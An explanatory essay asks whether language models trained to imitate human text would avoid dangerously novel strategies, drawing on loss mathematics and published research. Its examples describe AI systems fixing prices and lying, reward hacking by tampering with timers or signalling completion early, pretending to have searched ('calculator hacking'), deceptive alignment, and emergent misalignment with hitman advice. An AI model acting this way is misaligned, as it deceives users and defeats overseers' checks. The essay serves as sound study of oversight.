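# Are imitation-trained language models too typical to find dangerously novel solutions?

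## The argument from typicality and the training behind it

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers first train it to predict an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and then train it to follow instructions and succeed at tasks. Because the first stage is a kind of imitation, some researchers expect the model's behaviour to stay roughly within the range of human behaviour.

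The typicality argument is that a model trained to imitate human text will not find dangerously novel solutions. Suppose an engineer asks a model to make a slow program run twice as fast. By this argument, the model learned from engineers' code and their discussions of code, so it will probably do what engineers do, such as storing results that the program keeps recomputing (caching) or rewriting the slowest loop, and seems unlikely to find a trick that nobody has ever used and nobody is prepared for.

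"Dangerous" and "novel" are separate properties. A strategy is dangerous if carrying it out would do serious harm, and novel if it lies outside human practice, meaning the recorded or sampleable strategies that people have used on that kind of task. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had to run a business for maximum profit. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. This behaviour is harmful but not novel, since laws against price-fixing exist because people do it. They also mention neural networks that started from random values and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from human games. A Go move that no human would have played is novel but harmless. The typicality argument is about strategies that are both harmful and so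 unlike what people do that nobody is watching for them.

### Learning to predict text

Training begins with text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes the beginning of a passage and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next in the passage slightly more probable. Many repetitions of this produce a base model. This stage is called pretraining, and also likelihood training because it makes the training text as probable as possible under the model.

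Predicting text can require knowing how to carry out a procedure. Marks and colleagues give the example of a document that reads "What is 347 × 28?" and then begins a worked solution, which a model needs the procedure for long multiplication to continue correctly. The training task also doesn't describe what happens inside the model. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* illustrates this with a finding from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents the relevant quantities as helix-like curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates those curves to compare one quantity with another. This mechanism emerged because it helped with prediction, without any programmer putting it there.

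A program generates text from a model by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text. A token with a probability of 1% comes up about once in a hundred draws, unless the operator lowers the "temperature", which concentrates the draws on the most likely tokens.

A base model continues a document, and the continuation may or may not be an answer. A finished assistant can do the same without the usual chat formatting. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the line "Please write me a poem about cats", it continued with the closing brackets and metadata of a programmer's notebook file, apparently because the line looked like a field in such a file.

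### What the prediction loss measures

The surprisal of an event is the negative logarithm of the probability that some predictor gave to it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An event with a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.105 nats, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.303. The prediction loss is the average surprisal of the training text under the model. Write p for the distribution that the human text comes from and q for the model's distribution:

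loss(q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another:

KL(p || q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)] = Σ p(x) ln p(x) − Σ p(x) ln q(x)

The last term is the loss. Moving the other term across gives

loss(q) = H(p) + KL(p || q), where H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

H(p) is the entropy of the human text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. It contains no q, so nothing the training does to the model can change it. Any reduction in the loss is therefore an equal reduction in KL(data || model), and minimising the one is the same as minimising the other. This holds for whole documents as well as for single tokens, because the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and so their surprisals add up. (Real training sees only a finite sample from p, and how a model behaves away from that sample is a further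 question.)

Take a made-up case with two outcomes. At the point where an engineer names her fix for a slow program, 90% of human texts say "cache the results" and 10% say "rewrite the loop". A half-trained model gives each of them 50%. Then

KL(data || model) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

The entropy of the human choice is 0.325 nats. Adding the divergence gives 0.693, the loss of a model that gives each option equal probability. If training brings the model to 90% and 10%, the divergence falls to zero and the loss stops at 0.325. This ideal model recommends caching nine times in ten and rewrites the loop one time in ten, as people do. "Typical" here means having the same spread as human text, including rare choices, and not just repeating the most common answer.

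KL divergence is not symmetric (with the model first, the same example gives 0.511 nats). The direction matters because KL(data || model) grows without limit as the model's probability for something people write goes to zero, but rises by only 0.105 nats if the model puts a tenth of its probability on things nobody writes.

### From base model to deployed system

The easiest way to make a base model act as an assistant is to show it a document in which an assistant is already helping someone. Marks and colleagues cite an early version from 2021, in which the prompt was fourteen earlier conversations with a helpful assistant. The model is still only predicting text, but a helpful reply is now the most likely continuation.

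Developers also change the weights. In instruction tuning, they continue the likelihood training on requests paired with good answers. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the kind they prefer more probable. Sometimes another model compares the answers instead.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL) drops the comparison and rewards the model for results. The developer picks tasks that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests. The model makes many rollouts, each a complete attempt from prompt to final answer or action. The program rewards the attempts that succeed, and training makes them more probable. In this setting researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

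Likelihood training teaches a model to predict text that somebody wrote, but models are now also trained with outcome-based RL, which strengthens the model's own attempts according to their results. If the reward for speeding up a program is based on its measured running time, a model can earn reward by caching results or by tampering with the clock. Tampering with the clock is reward hacking, earning reward in a way that the designers did not intend.

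A common precaution is to discourage the policy from drifting away from the base model by subtracting from its reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the two. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this penalty becomes unreliable for advanced agents.

How much each training stage contributes depends on how one counts. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) gives guesses, which he calls somewhat made up, for the chance that a model correctly answers a request for a difficult proof. The chance is 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after RL on checkable answers. Pretraining supplies 47 of the total gain of about 49.5 factors of ten, which is why Byrnes credits imitation with nearly all of the ability of current models. But for someone who wants a proof, the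 later training makes the model useful by raising the chance from 0.1% to 30%.

The finished model then becomes part of a larger system, in which software runs the commands the model writes and feeds the results back as new text. One rollout can therefore last hundreds of steps and use a web browser, a code editor or a company's accounts. The operator can also start many rollouts on the same task and keep the one that scores best on some test. A single sample from the model is thus only one part of what produces the system's output.

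### The five premises

The typicality argument concludes that a model will not find dangerously novel solutions because it learned by predicting human text. This inference depends on five premises, all of which must be true. If any of them is false, that reason for confidence is gone, but this does not by itself show that any model is dangerous.

1. Likelihood training yields human-typical outputs. Sampling from a model that has learned to predict human text mostly gives what people would produce in the same situation, at roughly the rates at which they produce it. If this is false the argument never gets started, since a base model with no further training could already come up with strategies from outside human practice.

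2. What is typical of human text is foreseeable by overseers, the people who, with their tools, must foresee or check what a model does. Surprisal is always relative to a predictor, and the model and the engineer are different predictors. Without this premise, a fix that is commonplace in some corner of the training text could have a low surprisal for the model and still catch the engineer unprepared.

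3. Familiar strategies are safe enough. People have laws, audits and habits of suspicion for tactics that they have met before, so a model that keeps to those tactics should do no more than tolerable harm. Suppose that is wrong. Then the rest of the argument shows only that the harm will take a recognisable form, as price-fixing does.

4. Typical single outputs make for typical behaviour of the whole deployed system. This premise carries the conclusion from one sample to an agent that takes hundreds of steps, or to a search that keeps one attempt out of thousands. If it fails, each step can look ordinary while the plan they add up to does not, and a selection procedure can pick out exactly the attempts that the model almost never makes.

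5. Later training on rewards does not move the model far from human practice. If it does, the argument might be perfectly sound for base models and have little bearing on the assistants and agents that companies actually sell.

The premises are a reconstruction, and each of the main writers on the question defends or attacks only part of the argument. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced pure imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction, but they explicitly exclude reinforcement-learning agents from this claim. Marks and colleagues propose that the later training of assistants mainly selects and refines one human-like character from the many that the base model can simulate, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, objects that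 predicting what a person will write can take more intelligence than writing it, so it would be surprising if a good predictor ended up thinking as people do. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, rejects that objection and grants that imitators are not ruthless by default. However, he expects any system that gets far beyond human data to do so by searching for whatever actions achieve its goals, and he expects such a system to be ruthless by default.

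## What likelihood training produces, and how far it stays human

Cohen and Hutter defend premise 1, that likelihood training yields human-typical outputs, for the most extreme kind of behaviour. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so an advanced one will probably imitate them well and not do this. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who disagrees has to show in detail how the training would fail.

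The loss gives this argument some mathematical support, though less than one might expect. Let A be a set of documents that no human would write, and let q(A) be the probability that the model produces one of them. People put all of their probability outside A, where the model has only 1 − q(A) left to spend. Even if the model spreads that remainder perfectly, its loss is −ln(1 − q(A)) above the minimum. So if D is the divergence KL(data || model) for whole documents,

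q(A) ≤ 1 − e^(−D)

With D = 0.01 nats, at most about 1% of the model's documents can come from A. But divergence adds up over tokens. A model that falls short of perfect prediction by only 0.01 nats per token has D = 10 over a 1,000-token document, which raises the bound to 99.995% and rules out almost nothing. This is a worst case. Most of a real model's divergence probably comes from small errors in the probabilities of ordinary words, although a low loss doesn't guarantee that.

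Taking over the world is also the easiest case for the argument, because no human has ever done it. But people regularly invent new frauds and new ways to break into computers. A faithful imitation of them would sometimes invent new ones too, and it would be much harder to distinguish from the people it imitates.

### Planners inside an imitator

Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers six arguments that an imitator would become dangerous anyway, usually because some planning process inside it takes over. They trace one of these, the Simplicity of Optimality argument, to the AI researcher David Krueger. It holds that "accomplish X" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X the way a human would". If some human actions in the data happen to be the best way to accomplish X, the model might explain them as optimal actions. Later, in a similar situation, it would do whatever is optimal, which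 could include seizing control of everything to make sure of X.

Cohen and Hutter object that the model has to predict the whole dataset. An explanation on which people act like people in most contexts and like perfect optimisers in a few special ones would be oddly complicated. Nobody has ever successfully taken over the world to make sure of achieving a goal. Even very thorough human work, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like that, so no human data fit the optimal explanation better than the human one. The Simplicity of Optimality argument seems to need "competence" to mean sensible, high-quality work when the model is learning and world domination when it acts.

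Yudkowsky's Rational Subroutine argument is that a model must be able to plan to imitate a person who plans, and a planner inside the model might find that gaining control over people is the best way to achieve its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that people plan in a limited and slightly lazy way, so imitating them doesn't require a planner that would use every resource in reach. They also point out that a planner only computes a plan. Part of the model might calculate which keystrokes would get computers manufactured, by way of emails and a bank account, but no computers would be made unless something sent the emails. The argument doesn't show why a process that exists to help predict text would send them.

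The point about unsent emails addresses the worry about a hidden planner that acts by itself. But when a user asks an agent for a plan, the surrounding software does send the emails. Safety then depends on the plan being the kind a person would make.

Cohen and Hutter are more hesitant about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model imitates people during training only to protect its own goals, then behaves differently after deployment. Such a model could have the same training loss as a genuine imitator, so premise 1 could fail without the loss showing it. Their main reply is that the hidden agent would have nothing useful to do during training. It would only approve the output of the part of the network that imitates people, and a constant "yes" could do that just as well, so further training should overwrite the agent. They say this argument is not conclusive, partly because it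 depends on the network's design.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that training on human text doesn't limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Its author picked 89 and 97, multiplied them and wrote "8633, 89, 97". A predictor reads 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to factor the product, as the predictor must.

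Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. To write the results section of a paper, scientists only have to run the experiment and report what happened, but a model predicting that section has to work out the result beforehand. Writers may also spend days on a passage that the model must predict with a small, fixed number of computing steps per token.

He then compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict which mistakes that person will make. She can play him convincingly, mistakes included, without being as error-prone as he is. His argument therefore doesn't directly contradict premise 1, because it is about the ability that good prediction requires, and premise 1 is about the text sampled from the model. A model that predicted the web page perfectly would produce a list of products and factors just like the author's. Its superhuman ability would show only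 if a user typed in a product whose factors nobody knew and let the model continue. So a model can produce human-looking text on ordinary prompts and still have abilities that no human author had.

In a critical reply to Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, accepts that predicting internet text has no ceiling at human intelligence. He rejects the further claim that the model's task is harder than being a human, arguing that human brains also predict their sensory inputs and that doing so perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Kulveit emphasizes that brains and models both have limited resources to allocate. Knowing what a loss function rewards is therefore little help in predicting what a system will learn, just as people's attempts to predict winning lottery numbers don't show that they can.

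Kulveit applies the same reasoning to errors. Reproducing the process that causes a person's systematic mistakes is often the most efficient way to predict them, while trying to predict the random ones would mostly waste effort. On this view, limited resources can lead a model to think more like a person, though he allows that they can also have the opposite effect.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that the model is a predictor and that in the limit it would become much smarter than a human. He asks whether a model's most useful reasoning is the internal work of predicting what a human would say, or the human reasoning that it predicts. One test is to ask a model to predict how a news story will end, and separately to predict the reasoning of a person working out the ending step by step. If the step-by-step version does better, some of the model's ability comes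 from copying human reasoning. Christiano thinks each version is better in some respects, and he expects AI to transform the world well before models get near perfect prediction. How human their reasoning is in the meantime is therefore an empirical question. The more a model relies on copied human steps, the more likely premise 1 is to hold, because the model would then reach its solutions by routes that people also use.

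### Playing better than every player in the data

A model can outperform everyone it imitates without having any new ideas. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, demonstrated this with chess. They trained networks of 50 million weights to predict, as text, human games from the online server Lichess, using only games by players rated below a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text included the moves and result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate a network, they had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. The network lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

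The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always picks its most probable move. They surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players at all.

To see why temperature matters, suppose that in some position people find the best move 60% of the time and make each of four different blunders 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, an ideal imitator chooses each move as often as they do. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At τ = 0.5 the best move's probability is 0.36 / (0.36 + 4 × 0.01) = 90%, and it approaches 100% as τ approaches zero. This amounts to a majority vote among the players, in which the blunders lose because they differ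 from one another. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their idealised setting, where every expert is equally likely to have supplied each example, the model can't beat the best expert at a temperature of 1, because its expected score is the average of the experts' scores.

But if most players make the same mistake, lowering the temperature makes it more frequent. Zhang and colleagues found less variety of moves in the data with higher rating limits, and they think this is why the 1500 network didn't play better than the players it learned from. They also found that the benefit of a lower temperature came mostly from a few positions. According to Stockfish's evaluations, it raised the network's chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions.

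The paper warns that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. That seems right, since at a low temperature the model plays the move it rates most typical. The networks played better than the players in their data, but their individual moves, at least, stayed within human practice. One case in the mathematical results might matter more outside chess. If each expert is good in one area and guesses at random elsewhere, low-temperature sampling can combine their strengths, producing a model that is competent in more areas than any of the experts.

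### Prompts that nobody has written

A model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of any prompt, including prompts unlike anything in the training text. For those prompts, it may be unclear what a person would write next, and the output depends on how the model generalises.

Users can create such prompts by requesting an ordinary kind of text with an unusual property. Tom Shlomi, a reader of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, notes that texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it. If the training text contained chess games with the winner announced first, a user could write that White wins and let the model supply White's moves. Shlomi thinks a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level this way. Another reader, titotal, replies that it would still be matching patterns in human games, whereas a program like Stockfish is built to win and far exceeds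 the best human players. Titotal has the stronger case for simple prompts like this. When White wins a human game, the most likely reason is that Black played badly, so announcing the result would make the model predict only slightly better moves for White. Announcing that White beats the strongest chess program would call for much better moves, but the model would have to extrapolate because it would have few or no human examples to learn from.

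Other prompts suggest that the author isn't human. Suppose a researcher gives a model the title and abstract of a paper dated 2060 that solves a famous problem, hoping that the model will write out the solution. If AI systems will probably write such papers by then, a model that predicts accurately will write what an AI would write instead of what a human would, and that AI might have harmful aims. The researcher can lower this risk by including details that make a human author more likely, such as a recent date and a known laboratory, but those details also make a solution far beyond present knowledge less likely.

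Cohen and Hutter consider a related worry, that a model might treat its own text as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continue the story by taking over the world. They answer that the human author of such a story wouldn't know how to take over the world. At best the author would describe the strategy in broad terms, and so would a model imitating them. This answer is convincing for fiction written by people, but it doesn't apply when the most plausible author of the text is an advanced AI.

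*Foom & Doom 2* mentions two observed cases in which models may not have generalised as a person would. One is jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The other is the death threats made by "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Both involve deployed chatbots, so they are only indirect evidence about base models. Byrnes adds that much of the training text is fiction or data dumps, so even perfect imitation of the text wouldn't be the same as imitating human conduct.

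A model can also create unusual prompts for itself, because every token it samples becomes part of the text it continues. If it is commenting on a chess game and writes that White has lost the queen when the queen is still on the board, the rest of its commentary builds on a position that never existed. A chess book would rarely contain such a mistake, so the training text contains few examples of how to continue after one.

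### Training text that AI systems wrote

So far the training text has been human. Web pages now also contain the output of earlier models, and a new model learns to predict that too. If a share a of the training text comes from AI systems, the distribution that a perfect predictor learns is

p = (1 − a) · p_human + a · p_AI

Suppose that earlier AI systems wrote 20% of the text on some task, and that a trick appears in 5% of their texts and in none of the human ones. A perfect predictor of all this text would use the trick 1% of the time. The earlier systems might have found the trick through reinforcement learning, and a model trained only to imitate text would still learn it from them.

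It is getting hard to be sure that a person wrote a given text. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tried to crowdsource human answers to three prompts to compare with language models' answers. They suspected that language models had written most of these answers, and they left the data out of their results. This small pilot doesn't measure the share of AI text in training sets, but it suggests that developers can't assume that text from people online is human-written.

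### Evidence that models give similar answers

If models reproduced the full spread of human writing, many samples from them should vary about as much as answers from many people. Jiang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that model answers vary very little. They tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests selected from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In their best-known example, 25 models each answered the request "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times. They reported that the 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

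The study measured how similar the answers were by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with related content get similar lists. It then computed the cosine similarity of pairs of answers, which is 1 for identical embeddings and near 0 for unrelated texts. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, and sometimes two gave exactly the same one.

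These models are chat assistants, so they were tuned further after likelihood training. Tuning can itself narrow the range of a model's answers. The results therefore describe the assistants people use and can't show how varied a base model would be.

Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and collected new ones from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Their main criticism is that *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same request with answers to different requests, which have a median similarity of only about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them. A fairer comparison uses pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs by having a language model label the idea in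 each answer and, separately, by finding clusters in the embeddings.

| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, with a sampling method meant to add variety | 81% | 61.2% |
| Different ideas, according to a language model's labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to embedding clusters | 61% | 32% |

High similarity is thus common even between different ideas. But the original pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so this doesn't explain all of the reported sameness. The evidence for the two clusters is weaker. Of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues could examine, 90.2% used the river metaphor, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used many other comparisons. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

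The biggest gap in the evidence on premise 1 is that neither group has a usable sample of human answers. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and if nine people in ten would also choose it, the models are imitating people faithfully. If only four in ten would, the models are less varied than people, and premise 1 is false as a claim about matching human rates. That would do little to weaken the typicality argument, because less varied outputs are easier to foresee.

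The sameness also depends on the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewordings such as telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery, or asking it to consider what most models would write and then do something different. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, a change that was not statistically significant. Users can easily get a model to give its most common answer less often, but simple rewording didn't clearly bring out more ideas. Metaphors are also a limited guide to strategies, because no test can show that an unusual metaphor works where a common one fails.

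### How far imitation alone can go

Byrnes accepts that imitation keeps current models fairly human, and he is pessimistic partly for that reason. In *Foom & Doom 2* he describes likelihood training as turning observations directly into behaviour. People don't work like this. When someone takes up skateboarding, people who admire them may want to try it, while people who despise them may be put off. A model copies without any such choice, so it takes on human habits along with human skills. Friendly behaviour in internet text is usually not the first step of a betrayal, so Byrnes thinks friendly behaviour from a pretrained model usually isn't either.

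He thinks the same mechanism limits what models can discover. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) and the discussion below it, he points out that humans went from the Stone Age to modern science without anyone supplying them with training data. He believes that millions of language models of today's kind, sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, could not make comparable progress. In his view, a model that read the diaries of a thousand people learning category theory, a branch of mathematics, would learn category theory and the usual beginners' misunderstandings, but it wouldn't learn the general process of making sense of something new well enough to invent a field by itself.

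Byrnes infers from this that danger will come in one of two ways. In the first, language models continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, never reach superintelligence, and are replaced by another kind of AI that does. In the second, someone modifies language models so that they can go far beyond human data. He expects the more capable system to be ruthless by default in both cases, which would mean that imitation kept AI safe only while AI's abilities were limited.

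One commenter objects that people invent things, so a perfect imitator of people would too. On this view, if language models fail to invent, they are imperfect imitators, and their failure doesn't show a limit on imitation itself. The commenter also asks whether a model could learn by imitation both how people invent and the social instincts that keep most human inventors from being ruthless. Byrnes answers that something in the box has to decide which new ideas to keep, and that over the centuries this selection would replace whatever the models had learned from people. This disagreement is hard to settle by looking at the finished systems of 2026, because they have also been trained with reinforcement learning, so their discoveries can't show what imitation alone would have achieved.

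Even if Byrnes is right about the limit, it supports the typicality argument less than it seems to, because it applies to long, independent progress of the kind that produced modern science. In the same dialogue, he agrees that today's models can go one small step beyond what others have done, which is what human experts at the frontier usually do. A dangerous strategy that nobody has prepared for might need only one such step.

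## New to the training data, or unforeseen by the overseer

Even a model that only does things people have done before could do something its overseers didn't foresee, contrary to premise 2, because no overseer knows everything that people have done.

### Two surprisals

Every action a model takes has a surprisal under the distribution of human text and a separate surprisal under the overseer's own expectations. Write p(x) for the probability of action x among people in the same situation, as human text records them, and o(x) for the probability that the overseer gave to x beforehand:

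surprisal in human text = −ln p(x)

surprisal for the overseer = −ln o(x)

Premise 2 requires that actions with a low surprisal in human text also have a low surprisal for the overseer. Better training can't make this true. If the model imitates people perfectly, its actions come from p, and the overseer's average surprisal is

−Σ p(x) ln o(x) = H(p) + KL(p || o)

This is the prediction loss with the overseer in place of the model. Training the model does not change KL(p || o), which falls only when the overseer learns more about what people do.

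The two surprisals can differ even for single words. Psycholinguists measure human expectations by cloze probability, which *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) defines as the share of people's guesses that match a particular word in a given sentence. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), as language models get better at predicting words, they fit human data better up to a point and then worse. A likely reason is that the models can draw on far more memory than human readers have. So a continuation can be quite predictable from the text and still surprise the person reading it.

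### Four cases

In this example, the engineer wants an audio-processing program to run twice as fast. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| | The overseer expects it | The overseer does not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| People do it | Caching results. Human text: 60%, 0.5 nats. Overseer: 70%, 0.4 nats. | Rounding tiny numbers to zero. Human text: 5%, 3.0 nats. Overseer: 0.01%, 9.2 nats. |
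| Nobody has done it | Reporting the finish too early. Human text: 0.001%, 11.5 nats. Overseer: 10%, 2.3 nats. | A trick that nobody has thought of. Human text: 0.001%, 11.5 nats. Overseer: 0.001%, 11.5 nats. |

Caching is the ordinary answer, whereas the rounding trick is specialist knowledge. Many processors are slow at arithmetic on numbers extremely close to zero, which turn up when a sound fades out, and audio programmers know of a processor setting that treats those numbers as zero. A web developer supervising the model may never have heard of this setting, and may not realise that it can also change the results of other calculations in the same program.

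For the early finish, suppose the company has just built a speed test that runs the clock until the program signals that it is done. Nobody has cheated on this test because it is new, but its designers noticed during a review that a program could send the signal first and do the work afterwards. If the model does this, the act is unprecedented, but somebody is already checking for it.

It is hard to give an example of a trick nobody has thought of, because anyone who describes one has already thought of it. One past case is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

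The typicality argument, if it works, rules out things that nobody has done. But anything the overseer doesn't expect, including the rounding trick, can catch them unprepared.

### Typical outputs that surprise people

Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for fifty years would get through about two billion words, less than a thousandth of a training set of ten trillion tokens. The training text contains the working knowledge of audio engineers, tax lawyers, locksmiths and fraudsters, and any one overseer has only a little of it. A model that reproduces this knowledge as often as people use it will regularly do things that are routine for some people but new to its overseer.

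Experts can also be surprised by material they know well when it turns up in an unexpected place. In *Emergent Misalignment*, researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively. AIs that want to enslave humanity are common in science fiction, so the training text must have contained many of them. Yet the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a *Nature* paper on the same phenomenon, says that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had predicted this. The effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o and almost absent in GPT-4o-mini, so trying the experiment on a small model first would have given little warning.

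This is only partly a counterexample to premise 2. One test measured the probability the model assigned to suggesting a hitman to a user who has had enough of their husband. People have often written about hitmen, but suggesting one is not a typical reply to such a complaint. The extra training had made a familiar kind of text likely in the wrong situation. The case does show that an overseer who knew everything in the training text still couldn't foresee the model's behavior without also knowing when the model will produce that text.

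### Teams, search tools and AI help

One reply is that the overseer is rarely one web developer. A company can put an audio programmer on the team, search the web, or ask another model. Asking another model looks especially effective, because a second model trained on similar text should propose the rounding trick about 5% of the time, the same rate as in human text. If the team asked it for 100 proposals before letting the agent act, the chance that all of them would miss the trick is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

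This deals with much of the problem when the trick is fairly common and there is time to check, but it works less well for rare tricks. If people use a trick once in 10,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that none of 1,000 proposals will include it, yet a model that attempts the task a million times would use it about 100 times. Searching the web requires a query, so an overseer who has never heard of the processor setting can look it up only after seeing the model use it. By then, an agent may have changed the program and moved on.

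Someone also has to read the list of proposals and recognise which ones would do harm. If the harmful trick is item 300 and everyone stopped reading at item 40, the team is unprepared even though it correctly predicted the trick. More help lowers the overseer's surprisal, but people still need time and judgment to turn predictions into precautions.

### The level of description

Both surprisals depend on what counts as the same action. Suppose a model recommends caching in a 400-token answer, with an average surprisal of 1 nat per token. The exact answer has a surprisal of 400 nats, and almost certainly nobody has written it before. But recommending caching has a surprisal of only 0.5 nats, because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that recommend it, which was 60% in the table.

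A broader description of a model's output never has a higher surprisal than a narrower one it includes, because grouping outputs adds up their probabilities. Nothing a coding agent does is new if it is described as "typing commands into a computer", but nearly everything is new if it is described in enough detail. A claim that a model does or doesn't produce novel strategies therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies how broadly the strategies are described.

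In a real example from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. The command itself was an ordinary use of the browser, but the conduct was new enough for the researchers to name it "calculator hacking" and class it as a new form of reward hacking. Described more broadly, the model was pretending to have done some work, which people often do.

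*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case in AlphaZero, a chess program with superhuman strength. In one position, AlphaZero made a familiar kind of bishop move as part of a possibly new plan to sacrifice the queen.

For safety, a prediction needs to be specific enough that somebody can check for the action it describes. "The model may cheat on the speed test" is likely to be right, but the designers can't tell from it what to look for. If the prediction is "The model may send the finish signal before the work is done", they can compare the time of the signal with the time of the last calculation. A filter that blocks particular commands needs an even more specific description. An overseer who foresees an action only in terms too broad to check for it is about as exposed as one who hasn't foreseen it at all.

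### Foreseeing the result without the moves

Yudkowsky's idea of Vingean uncertainty is that one can be confident about what a more capable agent will achieve without knowing what it will do. It is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write a convincing story about a mind much greater than his own. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue. Its programmers therefore couldn't predict its every move, but they knew it would try to win. As a chess program gets stronger, an onlooker becomes less sure of its next move and more sure of the result.

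Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. An onlooker assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make in a position, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The onlooker has the same expectations about either player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests that it has found something good, while one from RandomBlue is probably a bad move.

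A perfect imitator of people is more like RandomBlue, because it draws its actions from a distribution instead of searching for the best one. The comparison is imperfect, since the imitator draws from what people in general do, and some of them know more than the overseer. An odd-looking fix from the imitator may therefore be a mistake or an expert's trick. An odd-looking fix from a system that searches for the highest score is more likely to score well, whether or not anyone wanted it. How much a surprise should worry the overseer depends partly on whether later training on rewards leaves the model close to human practice (premise 5).

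Schut and colleagues tested how often four grandmasters would choose AlphaZero's move in chess puzzles that illustrated concepts extracted from the program. They chose it in 0% to 38% of cases before studying AlphaZero's solutions to similar puzzles, and in 42% to 58% afterwards. All four were current or former world champions, according to the journal version by Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), which describes the study as small and preliminary. The test was hard because the puzzles illustrated ideas at the edge of what people understand about chess. People can learn to foresee more of what a stronger player does, but these grandmasters still missed about half of AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions.

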